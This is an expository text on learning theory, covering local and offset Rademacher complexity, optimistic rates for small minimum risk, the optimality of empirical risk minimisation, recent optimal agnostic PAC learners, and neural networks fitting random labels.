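Koltchinskii's bound depends on the diameter of the set of predictors with excess risk at most r, measured by the root mean square of their differences. The bound doesn't require a Bernstein condition, but such a condition is one way to ensure that the diameter shrinks with r. If several predictors attain L*, as in the corner example, the diameter does not tend to zero and his basic bound is no longer tight, so he replaces the diameter with a finer description of the set. One of his aims was to fit the fast classification rates that Mammen and Tsybakov had found under noise conditions into a general theory.

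Van der Laan organises the whole derivation into three steps:

1. The basic inequality bounds the excess risk by a fluctuation of the loss difference.
2. A uniform local bound limits this fluctuation, for every h at once, to a constant times σ_h·ρ_n + ρ_n², apart from terms that depend on δ. Here σ_h is the standard deviation of the loss difference.
3. The Bernstein condition replaces σ_h by the square root of C times the excess risk, and solving the resulting inequality gives an excess risk of order C·(ρ_n² + ln(1/δ)/n) for bounded losses.

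The *critical radius* ρ_n is the smallest ρ at which the Rademacher complexity of functions with root mean square at most ρ is no larger than ρ². It corresponds to √r*, apart from the factor C. This definition is useful because ρ_n depends only on the class and the distribution of the data, and van der Laan lists its order for many standard classes. The table gives the squared radii for these classes, ignoring constants.

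| Class | ρ_n² | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictors that use s of p features | s·ln(ep/s)/n | 0.013 for s = 10, p = 1,000,000 |
| Functions of p variables with smoothness s > p/2 | n^(−2s/(2s+p)) | 0.005 for s = 2, p = 3 |
| Functions of one variable with bounded variation | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 |

In general r* depends on the unknown distribution, as Rad_n does. For convex classes, Bartlett and colleagues replace it with a fixed point that a learner can compute from the sample, by measuring complexity among predictors close to ĥ instead of h*. In a related result, they prove that the empirical fixed point is at most a constant times the true one. The constant is at least 3,969, so the result is useful for deriving rates but too loose for calculating numerical bounds.

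Kernel methods are a case where the calculation is easy. They fit linear predictors in a feature space that a similarity function, the kernel, defines. The learner forms the matrix of similarities between sample points, divides it by n and computes its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …. The fixed point is then at most a constant times the minimum over k of

k/n + √((λ_{k+1} + … + λ_n)/n).

If the similarities are at most 1, taking k = 0 gives a value of at most 1/√n, which is 0.01 at n = 10,000. If the eigenvalues are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the minimum over k at the same n is about 0.0013.

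### Squared loss over a non-convex class

If H is not convex, squared loss can be as hard as the 0–1 loss. Let H contain only the constant predictors 0 and 1, and let y be 1 with probability 0.508 and 0 otherwise. Each predictor's squared loss is 0 when it equals y and 1 otherwise, so this is again the problem of the two nearly equal coins. If the bias shrinks like 1/√n, no learner that must output 0 or 1 can guarantee an excess risk of smaller order than 1/√n, and no single C satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1 for all these biases.

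A learner that may output values between the two constants can do much better. It can predict the sample mean, which is close to 0.508 and has an average squared loss of about 0.25, while the better of the two constants has a risk of 0.492.

Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, discuss the general version, in which a learner has a list H of N bounded predictors and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. A *proper learner*, one that always outputs a predictor from H, cannot guarantee a rate better than 1/√n, but a suitable combination of predictors achieves ln(N)/n. Running ERM over all weighted averages does not achieve this rate in general, because the averages of 1,000 predictors can form a 999-dimensional set, and the excess risk of ERM over such a rich class can be far above ln(N)/n.

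### The offset method

Audibert's *star estimator* considers only some of these averages. It first finds an empirical risk minimiser ĥ in H, then outputs the point with the lowest empirical risk on any line segment from ĥ to another member of H. For the constants 0 and 1, the only segment is [0, 1], and the output is the sample mean.

Call the output h̃. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan showed in 2015 that, for squared loss, the star estimator satisfies

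L̂(h̃) ≤ L̂(h*) − γ·(1/n) Σ (h̃(x_i) − h*(x_i))²

on every sample, with γ = 1/18. The further h̃ is from h*, the more its empirical risk must be below that of h*. Kanade and colleagues call an inequality of this kind the *offset condition*. It restricts the learner, whereas the Bernstein condition restricts the class and the distribution.

When the offset condition holds, the usual splitting of the excess risk has an extra negative term. A predictor far from h* may have large fluctuations, but the quadratic term that we subtract is then large as well. After symmetrisation, the relevant quantity is the *offset Rademacher complexity*, in which the supremum is over

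(1/n) Σ [σ_i·g(x_i) − γ·g(x_i)²]

with g = h − h*. Kanade and colleagues also subtract γ·E g² inside the supremum. The effect is easiest to see for N fixed vectors of values a = (a_1, …, a_n). Let S_a be the sum of σ_i·a_i − γ·a_i². As in the proof of the finite-class lemma, the expectation of e^(λS_a) is at most e^((λ²/2 − λγ)·Σa_i²), and choosing λ = 2γ makes the exponent zero. The expected largest S_a is therefore at most ln(N)/(2γ), and dividing by n gives

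offset complexity ≤ ln(N)/(2γn).

The length of the vectors has dropped out, so there is no radius to choose and no fixed point to solve for.

Liang and colleagues had bounded only the expected excess risk in this way. That leaves a gap, because a learner that may output predictors outside H can have a negative excess risk. Large negative values on some samples can then hide large positive ones on others, and Markov's inequality does not apply. Audibert found that a well-known averaging method, exponential weighting, has the best possible expected excess risk but not the best possible high-probability bound. Kanade and colleagues close the gap for learners that satisfy the offset condition. They prove that the largest value of the offset process has a variance controlled by its own mean, so they need no separate assumption on the variance. For a bounded, K-Lipschitz loss with curvature γ,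 the star estimator has an excess risk of order

K²·ln(N/δ)/(γn)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem also covers several other learners:

- ERM over a convex class satisfies the offset condition whenever the Bernstein condition with β = 1 holds for all distributions. The proof applies the Bernstein condition to the distribution that puts equal weight on each sample point, for which ĥ is the best predictor.
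- The *midpoint estimator* keeps the predictors whose empirical risk is close to the lowest, averages each of them with ĥ, and outputs the average with the lowest empirical risk. It satisfies the condition up to an allowance of order ln(N/δ)/n.
- Mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that includes gradient descent, satisfies the condition for linear predictors if it stops at the right time. The proof shows that such a time exists, but it depends on h*, so the learner cannot compute it directly.

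For star-shaped classes, the offset complexity is never larger than the local Rademacher complexity, so for bounded losses the new theorem recovers the earlier rates up to constants. The theorem's constants are unspecified. Because the method relies on the curvature of the loss, it does not remove the 1/√n limit for ordinary classification. However, Kanade and colleagues mention that it can give fast rates without noise assumptions if the classifier may abstain.

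### Rates for one fixed distribution

The two-coin limit uses a different bias for each n, but in practice the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. *Universal rates* describe this case. A class has universal rate R(n) under ERM if, for every distribution, the expected excess risk is at most c_1·R(c_2·n), where the constants c_1 and c_2 may depend on the distribution.

Under mild measurability conditions, Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, classify every class of at least three binary classifiers by its universal rate under ERM, and find only three possible rates. The table compares these with the rates that hold for all distributions at once, and with the universal rates when some predictor in H has zero risk.

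| Class | All distributions at once | One fixed distribution | One fixed distribution, zero minimum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | n^(−1/2) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | n^(−1/2) | o(n^(−1/2)) | 1/n or ln(n)/n |
| Infinite VC dimension | no guarantee | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The entry o(n^(−1/2)) means that √n times the expected excess risk tends to zero for every distribution. Localisation explains this rate, because in a class of finite VC dimension, predictors whose excess risk tends to zero must approach the best predictors, or limits of predictors in H. The variance of the relevant loss differences therefore tends to zero, and the fluctuations shrink faster than 1/√n. The Bernstein condition specifies how quickly the variance shrinks. Without it, the variance can shrink arbitrarily slowly, and no faster rate holds for every distribution.

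ERM can converge slowly on the class of classifiers that output 1 on a single whole number and 0 elsewhere. Let the number k occur with probability p_k, and let its label be 1 with a probability below ½ by about 1/√(p_k·n_k). In a sample of size n_k, the probability that most labels at k are 1 does not shrink as k grows. When this happens, ERM picks the classifier for k, provided the sample sizes n_k are far enough apart that smaller numbers have clear majorities of 0s and larger ones have hardly appeared. The excess risk of this classifier is of order √(p_k/n_k). Since n_k can be chosen after p_k and made as large as necessary, this exceeds any given o(n^(−1/2)) rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

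Hanneke and Xu also show that the rate depends on the complexity of the near-optimal classifiers. They consider classes in which training errors converge uniformly to risks under every distribution, at a speed that may depend on the distribution. They group the distributions by the best classifier h*. If, under each distribution in a group, every classifier's excess risk is either zero or at least some positive gap, the rate is exponential, even for an infinite class. If this fails but the classifiers with small positive excess risk have finite VC dimension under each distribution, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)), even when the whole class has infinite VC dimension.

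## Small minimum risk, and whether empirical risk minimisation is optimal

On 10,000 examples, a classifier with a risk of 0.5 makes about 5,000 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 50. One with a risk of 0.01 makes about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The second classifier's training error varies only a fifth as much, but the three-term bound has the same confidence term for both. Bounds that contain L* as a factor use this difference. They are usually called *optimistic* bounds or, in online learning, *first-order* bounds. With L* as a parameter, we can also ask whether some other learner does better than ERM.

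### The variance of a small loss

A loss ℓ between 0 and B satisfies ℓ² ≤ B·ℓ. If its mean is L*, its mean square is at most B·L*, and so is its variance. The excess risk depends on differences between losses, and the same reasoning covers those. The difference between two numbers in [0, B] is no larger than the larger of them, so its square is at most B times their sum. Taking expectations gives

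E(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*})² ≤ B·(L(h) + L*) = B·(L(h) − L*) + 2B·L*.

Without the last term, this would be the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and C = B. The inequality requires no assumption about noise, because two classifiers that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. But the last term doesn't shrink as h approaches h*. Two classifiers with risk L* may disagree on a fraction 2L* of the inputs, so for a fixed L* above zero the excess-risk bound eventually returns to the rate 1/√n, with a smaller constant.

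For a finite class, the inequality fits into the circular argument from the discussion of local complexity. With N classifiers, B = 1 and excess risk x,

x ≤ √(2(x + 2L*)·ln(N/δ)/n) + ln(N/δ)/(3n).

The table shows the solution for 1,000 classifiers, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The three-term bound is 0.062 in every row.

| L* | Limit on excess risk |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.0077 |
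| 0 | 0.0026 |

When L* = 0, a more direct argument gives an even smaller bound. ERM then returns a classifier with no training errors. Any classifier with risk above ε has probability at most e^(−nε) of making no mistakes on n examples. By a union bound over the class, ERM's risk is at most ln(N/δ)/n, or 0.001, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### ERM on classes of finite VC dimension

Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, state the corresponding bound for infinite classes, which they derive from work by Li, Long and Srinivasan. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

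√(L*·(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

If L* is a constant such as 0.2, the square-root term dominates for large n, and the bound is of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), as in the three-term bound with chaining. If L* is zero, that term vanishes and the bound shrinks like ln(n)/n.

The factor ln(1/L*) reflects the number of alternatives to h*. A class of VC dimension d can contain about (1/L*)^d clearly different classifiers that each disagree with h* on about a fraction L* of the inputs, and the logarithm of that number is d·ln(1/L*).

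For d = 10, n = 100,000, L* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0013 if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 0.011 for √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). Including the two logarithmic factors raises the bound to 0.0032.

The saving is larger when expressed in examples. To reach an excess risk of ε, ERM needs a sample of order

((d + ln(1/δ))/ε)·((L* + ε)/ε),

again without logarithms. With L* = 0.01, an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 2,600 examples, where the bound without L* would require 130,000. The sample size grows like 1/ε as long as ε is not much below L*, and like 1/ε² after that. For an excess risk of 0.001, the two figures are about 140,000 and 13 million.

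### Smooth losses

For real-valued predictors, the contraction inequality bounds the complexity term by 2K·Rad_n(H), where K is the largest slope of the loss. This term stays at order 1/√n even when L* is zero. For squared loss, the slope also grows with the error, so K depends on the worst prediction that any member of H could make.

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, remove both drawbacks at once. They call a loss *smooth* with constant κ if its slope changes by at most κ·|u − v| between any two predictions u and v. (They write H for this constant, which here denotes the class.) The loss ½(u − y)² has κ = 1. For a non-negative smooth loss, the excess risk of ERM is, up to logarithms, of order

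κ·Rad_n² + √(κ·L*)·Rad_n.

Since Rad_n is typically of order 1/√n, this gives 1/n when L* = 0 and √(L*/n) when L* is larger.

The reason is that a smooth function that cannot go below zero must be nearly flat where it is nearly zero. Let f be non-negative with smoothness constant κ, and move from t to another point r. The slope in between differs from f′(t) by at most κ·|r − t|, so

0 ≤ f(r) ≤ f(t) + f′(t)·(r − t) + κ·(r − t)².

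Choosing r = t − f′(t)/(2κ) turns the right-hand side into f(t) − f′(t)²/(4κ). As this cannot be negative,

|f′(t)| ≤ √(4κ·f(t)).

For ½(u − y)², the slope is exactly √(2f) in absolute value, so the lemma's bound is loose by a factor of about 1.4. The absolute loss |u − y| is not smooth, and its slope is 1 in absolute value however small the loss is.

The heuristic argument that follows from the lemma is short. Only the slope near ĥ should matter, and the lemma suggests that it is about √(4κ·L(ĥ)). Using this in place of K gives

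L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4√(κ·L(ĥ))·Rad_n.

The risk of ĥ is now on both sides. Whenever x ≤ a + c√x, it is also true that x ≤ a + c² + c√a, and therefore

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 16κ·Rad_n² + 4√(κ·L*)·Rad_n.

The gap in this argument is that the contraction inequality needs a limit on the slope at every example, and a low average loss does not prevent a large loss on a few of them. Srebro and colleagues therefore work with the predictors whose empirical risk is at most r. They show that the losses of these predictors have complexity at most

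21·√(6κr)·ln(64n)^(3/2)·Rad_n(H),

and then solve for the fixed point in r, as with local Rademacher complexity. To prove this limit, they pass from Rademacher complexity to covering numbers, where smoothness can take effect example by example, and back again. The detour produces the logarithms. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

C·[√L*·(√κ·ln(n)^(3/2)·Rad_n + √(B·ln(1/δ)/n)) + κ·ln(n)³·Rad_n² + B·ln(1/δ)/n],

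where C is below 100,000 and Rad_n is the worst-case complexity of H, defined with an absolute value.

The range B of the loss appears only next to ln(1/δ), so a large range affects the confidence terms but not the complexity terms. Suppose the weights have length at most 10, the inputs have length at most 1, the targets lie between −10 and 10, the loss is ½(u − y)², and L* = 0.1. Errors can reach 20, so K = 20, and at n = 10,000 the complexity term from the contraction inequality is 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, κ·Rad_n² + √(κ·L*)·Rad_n is only 0.042.

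The constants and logarithms in the theorem undo this gain at any realistic sample size, since ln(n)³ alone is about 780 here. But for convex losses and linear predictors, Srebro and colleagues prove a much sharper bound for a different learner. It goes through the sample once, takes one gradient step per example, and averages the weights from all the steps. Its expected excess risk is at most

4κb²/n + 2√(κ·b²·L̄/n),

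where b² is half the largest squared length of the weights and L̄ is an upper limit on L*, which the learner must know to set the step size. With L̄ = 0.1, this is 0.065 in the example. A version of ERM with a penalty on the length of the weights has a bound of the same form, but larger constants raise it to 2.3.

### Why smoothness is necessary

An example adapted from Srebro and colleagues shows that a non-smooth loss can keep the excess risk at order 1/√n even when L* = 0. The inputs are 2n orthogonal vectors of length 1, all equally likely. Each has a target of +1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n), chosen by a coin flip before sampling. The weight vector with these targets as its coordinates has length 1 and predicts every target exactly, so L* = 0. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen and gives no information about the signs of their targets. Under the absolute loss, any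 prediction at an unseen input has an average loss of at least 1/√(2n) over the two signs. The expected risk of every learner is therefore at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 at n = 10,000.

Under squared loss, the same lack of information about unseen inputs adds much less risk, because a smooth loss penalises small errors only lightly and this class allows only small errors on most inputs. The average loss at an unseen input is at least 1/(2n), which a learner attains by predicting zero, so the lower limit on the expected risk is 1/(4n), or 0.000025.

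The number of inputs in the example grows with n. When the dimension is fixed, smoothness is unnecessary. The table, adapted from Srebro and colleagues, gives the rates for ERM, omitting logarithmic factors. The middle column assumes bounded predictors of dimension d, and the last column assumes only that Rad_n is at most √(R/n) for some R.

| Loss | Finite dimension d | Limited Rademacher complexity |
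|---|---|---|
| Slope at most K | dK/n + √(dK·L*/n) | K·√(R/n) |
| Smooth with constant κ | dκ/n + √(dκ·L*/n) | κR/n + √(κR·L*/n) |
| Squared loss | d/n | R/n + √(R·L*/n) |

In the last row, the curvature of squared loss removes the dependence on L* only in finite dimension. In high dimension, noise of variance L* can be spread over √(n/L*) orthogonal inputs. Each input then appears about √(n·L*) times, and the average of its targets has variance √(L*/n), so no theorem can remove that term for this class.

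A low L* and curvature can also work together to reduce the bound. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Rates of ERM and Stochastic Approximation*, assume that the squared distance from any weight vector to the nearest risk minimiser is at most a constant times the excess risk to the power θ, with θ between 0 and 1. For smooth convex losses with bounded slope, they bound the excess risk by a term of order d/n + (d·L*/n)^(1/(2−θ)), up to logarithms. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and L* = 0.01, this expression falls from 0.0011 for θ near 0 to 0.0002 for θ = ½. Because the condition uses the nearest minimiser, it can hold when several predictors attain L*, whereas the usual Bernstein condition with a single h* may fail in that case.

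### What no learner can beat

Judging whether ERM uses the sample well requires a lower bound on the excess risk of any learner at a given L*. The problem of the two nearly equal coins gives part of this bound. Suppose the contested input occurs with probability only 2L* and every other input has a known label. The minimum risk is then just under L*. With 10,000 examples and L* close to 0.01, the contested input appears about 200 times, and a majority vote on 200 flips is wrong 5% of the time if the coin's bias is 0.058. A wrong choice adds twice that bias on 2% of the inputs, which is an excess risk of 0.0023. When the contested input was the only one, the corresponding excess risk was 0.016.

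In general, no learner can guarantee an excess risk below a constant times

√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

for every class of VC dimension d and every distribution with minimum risk L*. This limit goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s. The last term is there because inputs with probability of order 1/n may not appear in the sample at all.

The bound for ERM exceeds this limit by a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(n/d) in the second. Each factor multiplies only the part of its term that contains d. The factors could arise because the proof is loose or because ERM is not optimal.

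When L* = 0, empirical risk minimisation is known to be suboptimal for some classes, because every proper learner for them has a risk of order d·ln(n/d)/n. Hanneke showed in 2016 that a learner allowed to output classifiers outside the class can attain d/n. Simpler methods also attain it, including bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random resamples of the data, and a majority vote among three classifiers with no training errors, each trained on its own part of the sample.

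### A class on which every proper learner falls short

When L* is above zero, Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner that must choose a classifier from H cannot avoid the factor √ln(1/L*). In their construction there are about d/L* inputs, and every correct label is +1. H contains all classifiers that output −1 on exactly d of the inputs and +1 on the rest, so each classifier is wrong only on its own d inputs. One set of d inputs, unknown to the learner, is slightly rarer than the others, and the best classifier is the one that outputs −1 on that set.

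ERM puts its errors on the d inputs that appear least often in the sample. If the hidden set is random, this is the most sensible choice for any proper learner. But there are so many ordinary inputs that some will by chance appear less often than the rare ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, d = 10 and n = 100,000. An ordinary input appears about 100 times, give or take 10, and a rare one about 80 times. Roughly 1% of the 990 ordinary inputs have counts below about 77. That is about 10 inputs, the same number as in the hidden set. Typically, about two thirds of the ten inputs that ERM picks are ordinary. Each of these adds 0.0002 to the risk, so the excess risk is about 0.0013, compared with a minimum risk L* of 0.008.

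The logarithm arises because, among d/L* inputs, the d lowest counts fall about √ln(1/L*) standard deviations below the average, so the rare inputs can have expected counts that far below the average and still go undetected. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every proper learner, some hidden set makes the excess risk at least a constant times √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) with probability at least 1/16. This holds when L* is below some constant and above a constant times d·ln(n/d)/n.

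The problem is trivial if the learner may choose a predictor outside H. Every label in the sample is +1, and the predictor that always outputs +1 has zero risk, which is lower than L*. This predictor is not in H, because every member of H outputs −1 somewhere.

However, ERM falls short of the optimal rate by only a small factor, √ln(1/L*), which is 2.1 for L* = 0.01 and 3.0 for L* = 0.0001. When L* is a constant, ERM has the best possible rate. The construction also concerns the worst class of a given VC dimension, and ERM may lose nothing on many other classes.

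### Learning from disagreement

Hanneke and colleagues also give an improper learner that avoids the factor unless L* is very small. Their idea is that near-optimal classifiers either agree so often that ERM is good enough, or disagree in a way that makes the rest of the problem easier.

If any two near-optimal classifiers disagree on at most a fraction L*/ln(1/L*) of the inputs, the difference between their training errors has a small enough variance to cancel the logarithmic factor. ERM then has an excess risk of order √(L*·d/n).

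Otherwise the learner finds two near-optimal classifiers that disagree more often. Suppose both have risk 0.010 and disagree on 0.4% of the inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so these inputs contribute 0.002 to each one's risk on average. Both are wrong on only 0.8% of the inputs, so the minimum risk on the inputs where they agree is about 0.008 instead of 0.010.

The learner discards the inputs where the pair disagrees and looks for another such pair on the rest. After about ln(1/L*)·ln ln(1/L*) rounds, the minimum risk on the remaining inputs has fallen to L*/ln(1/L*), and running ERM on them no longer incurs the extra factor. The discarded inputs have total probability at most 8L*. A second run of ERM handles them, and its larger error matters little because such inputs are rare.

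To classify a new input, the learner checks whether any of its pairs disagree on it and uses the corresponding one of the two ERM classifiers. The combination usually lies outside H. Its excess risk is of order

√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + ln(n/d)⁵·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The square-root term matches the lower bound, but the other term has five logarithmic factors, mostly because each round needs its own share of the sample. In the example with d = 10 and n = 100,000, that term is 8.6 before constants, so the improvement applies only to much larger samples. The learner must also know δ in advance, which ERM does not require. Hanneke and colleagues know of no efficient way to find two near-optimal classifiers that disagree often, even for classes on which ERM runs efficiently.

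### An optimal learner at every L*

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, remove the remaining logarithms. They construct a learner that needs to know neither L* nor δ and satisfies, for every distribution and every δ up to ½, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h̃) ≤ L* + 7·10⁸·[√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n],

where h̃ is its output. Apart from the constant, this is the lower limit, so the best possible rate is now known for every L*.

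The proof starts with a simpler task, in which a learner sees n inputs and all their labels except one, and has to predict the missing label. Each labelling of the n inputs is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two labellings that differ in a single place. When one label is missing, the learner knows the edge but not which end is correct. A prediction rule therefore chooses a direction for every edge, with the arrow pointing at the predicted labelling. If v is the true labelling and we hide each label in turn, the rule makes one mistake for each edge at v whose arrow points away from v.

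The aim is for every corner v to have few such arrows compared with ρ(v), the number of mistakes that the best classifier in H makes on v. Not every corner can have few arrows, because each edge points away from one of its ends. Averaged over all 2^n labellings, any rule is wrong half the time. The lowest training error on random labels averages ½ − ½·R̂ad_n(H), so the rule's average error exceeds it by exactly half the empirical Rademacher complexity. For the thresholds on two points, whose complexity is 0.75, the rule's average error is 0.5 and the lowest training error averages 0.125.

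Most labellings look random, though, and the learner needs a much smaller excess on labellings close to the class. In 1999, Long found directions that work for the whole cube, but they allow up to 15·ρ(v) mistakes at v, plus a multiple of d. A factor of 15 on the minimum risk L* is far too large unless L* is close to zero.

Mathiasen and colleagues reduce the factor to 1 with a lemma whose proof resembles the derivation of the three-term bound. A coin flip for each of the n examples decides whether it goes into a training half T. ERM is run on T, and the resulting predictor is used to predict the labels outside T. For each example p, let w_v(p) be the probability of a wrong prediction at p when v is the true labelling, given that p is outside T.

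- The label of p plays no part in its own prediction. If v and v′ differ only at p, the prediction is the same for both and wrong for exactly one, so w_v(p) + w_{v′}(p) = 1. The weights therefore divide each edge between its two ends.
- For any set D of examples, the sum of w_v(p) over D is twice the expected number of mistakes in D outside T. That number equals the mistakes in D inside T plus a sum with random signs, +1 outside T and −1 inside.
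- ERM makes no more mistakes on T than the best classifier for the full sample does, and T contains half of that classifier's mistakes on average. Twice the expected number of mistakes inside T is thus at most ρ(v).
- Twice the expected signed sum is at most the Rademacher complexity of H on D, without the factor 1/n. Chaining limits this to 60·√(d·|D|), where |D| is the number of examples in D.

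Together these facts imply that the sum of the weights over D is at most ρ(v) + 60·√(d·|D|). The proof uses the VC dimension only in the chaining step.

If D had to be the full sample, the last term would be 60·√(dn), which leads back to the ordinary rate √(d/n). Earlier work by Dughmi, Kalayci and York had this form. The new lemma uses one set of weights for every D at the same time, and this freedom is what brings in L*. To turn the weights into arrows, Mathiasen and colleagues use Hall's theorem, which requires a check for each set U of corners: the number of edges inside U must not exceed the total number of outgoing arrows allowed at its corners. At each corner, D need only contain the directions that lead to another corner of U. The number of these directions is itself limited by the number of edges in U, so substituting the bound back into itself gives a smaller one, much as in the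 circular argument for a finite class. The result is a rule that makes at most

ρ(v) + 120·√(d·ρ(v)) + 7,202·d

mistakes on any labelling v, without any assumption about where the examples came from.

This controls only the average error. As with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, the high-probability bound might be no better than Markov's inequality gives. The learner therefore trains the rule on the first k examples, then on the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, and averages the predictions. Each new example tests the predictor trained on the examples before it, and concentration inequalities for such sequences give the right dependence on δ.

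The average is a score between −1 and 1, which can be read as a randomised prediction. Taking its sign could double the risk, which is harmless when L* = 0 but would otherwise ruin a bound on the excess risk. Instead, the learner sets aside a third of the sample and runs ERM on it to choose the threshold above which the score counts as +1. Threshold rules are such a simple class that Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson's theorem on local Rademacher complexity bounds the extra risk from this step without a logarithm of n. The algorithm improves on ERM but still uses it in the final step, and the proof of the lemma uses it too.

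To find the proof, Mathiasen and colleagues used OpenAI's language models GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to study special cases, such as intervals and rectangles, which led them to the general lemma. They later gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single prompt that stated the lemma without a hint and outlined the other steps. In 11 of 16 runs, it produced an essentially correct outline of the lemma's proof and completed the other steps.

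### The size of the constants

With d = 10, L* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound with 7·10⁸ falls below 1 only when n reaches roughly 6·10¹⁶. A sharper form of the theorem, with 2·10⁸ and ln(48/δ), gives a bound below 1 only when n reaches about 7·10¹⁵. The three-term bound with the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the excess risk of ERM to 0.053 at n = 100,000.

Most of the constant comes from the choice of threshold. The bound for the averaged score, read as a randomised prediction, has a constant of 17,000 and falls below 1 at about 80 million examples. The validation step multiplies that constant by nearly 2,000, and the rest of the increase comes from dividing the sample into three parts and simplifying the logarithm. A better analysis of the validation step might greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but the current theorem settles the rate without giving a usable numerical guarantee.

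The learner is also impractical because, as described, it chooses a direction for every edge of a cube with 2^n corners, which is infeasible even with 100 examples.

### Variants of the problem

Two other papers extend the question beyond ordinary binary classification. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound at fixed L* for problems with more than two labels. Its examples combine a noisy part with a noise-free part. The Natarajan dimension measures the difficulty of the noisy part, and the DS dimension measures the difficulty of the noise-free part; both generalise the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) treats classifiers that may be undefined on some inputs. It also shows that its learner can compete with the expected minimal empirical risk, E L̂(ĥ), instead of the minimum risk.

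In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), "deterministic" refers to the labels. Each input has one fixed label, but H need not contain a classifier that produces all of them, so L* consists entirely of approximation error. A learner can exploit this by memorising the sample. It runs ERM, then replaces the resulting classifier's prediction with the known label on every input in the sample.

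How much this helps depends on the *diameter* M of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. For a class with two members, Ben-David and colleagues prove that ERM with memorisation reaches an excess risk of ε with probability at least 1 − δ from

8·(M^(1/3)·ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2·ln(4/δ))/ε

examples. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 28,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and 280,000 for ε = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality for ERM on two classifiers, with no assumption about the labels, requires about 60,000 and 6 million. For a class of VC dimension d and finite diameter, the sample size is of order M^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithms and terms that depend on δ, and for some classes no learner can do better.

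The cube root comes from a balance between two ways to learn. In the hardest cases, there are many rare inputs, and a single flip of a slightly biased coin fixed the label of each. A learner can memorise these labels one at a time or try to detect the direction of the bias. Learning is most difficult when the bias is just small enough for both methods to fail.

These sample sizes do not involve L*, so the result does not change the optimistic bounds, which depend on L*. It also does not reduce the sample needed for most familiar classes. Linear classifiers, for example, have infinite diameter because two of them can disagree on infinitely many inputs, and every class of infinite diameter still needs a sample of order at least ln(1/δ)/ε². Memorising labels does not help when no input appears twice.

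## Classes rich enough to fit random labels

Some classes of neural networks are so rich that they can memorise the labels of an entire training set. Suppose H can produce every labelling of the n sample points. For ±1 classifiers, the Rademacher complexity of H is then 1, and so is the complexity term for the 0–1 loss. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the three-term bound is

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 1.011.

This bound is vacuous, and the bound for a class that falls slightly short of perfect memorisation is little better. If the class's lowest training error on random binary labels averages 5%, the complexity term is still 0.9.

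A network with only 2n + p weights can fit any outputs to any n distinct inputs with p coordinates, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Their network projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. It has n hidden units, and the j-th is zero for the first j − 1 inputs along the line and positive for the rest. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time, the first to fit the first label, the second to fit the second, and so on. For 50,000 small colour images with 2,352 coordinates each, this takes 102,352 weights.

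### The random-label experiments

That construction does not cover networks of ordinary shape trained in the ordinary way, so Zhang and colleagues tested some on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same training settings. The table shows the results without explicit regularisation. Every network reached zero training error on the true labels.

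| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels. With dropout and weight decay, two standard forms of regularisation, the error was 8.8%.

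Gradient training may not find the best fit in the class, but the best fit is at least as good as the one it finds. So if gradient training can fit random labels, the class's Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum.

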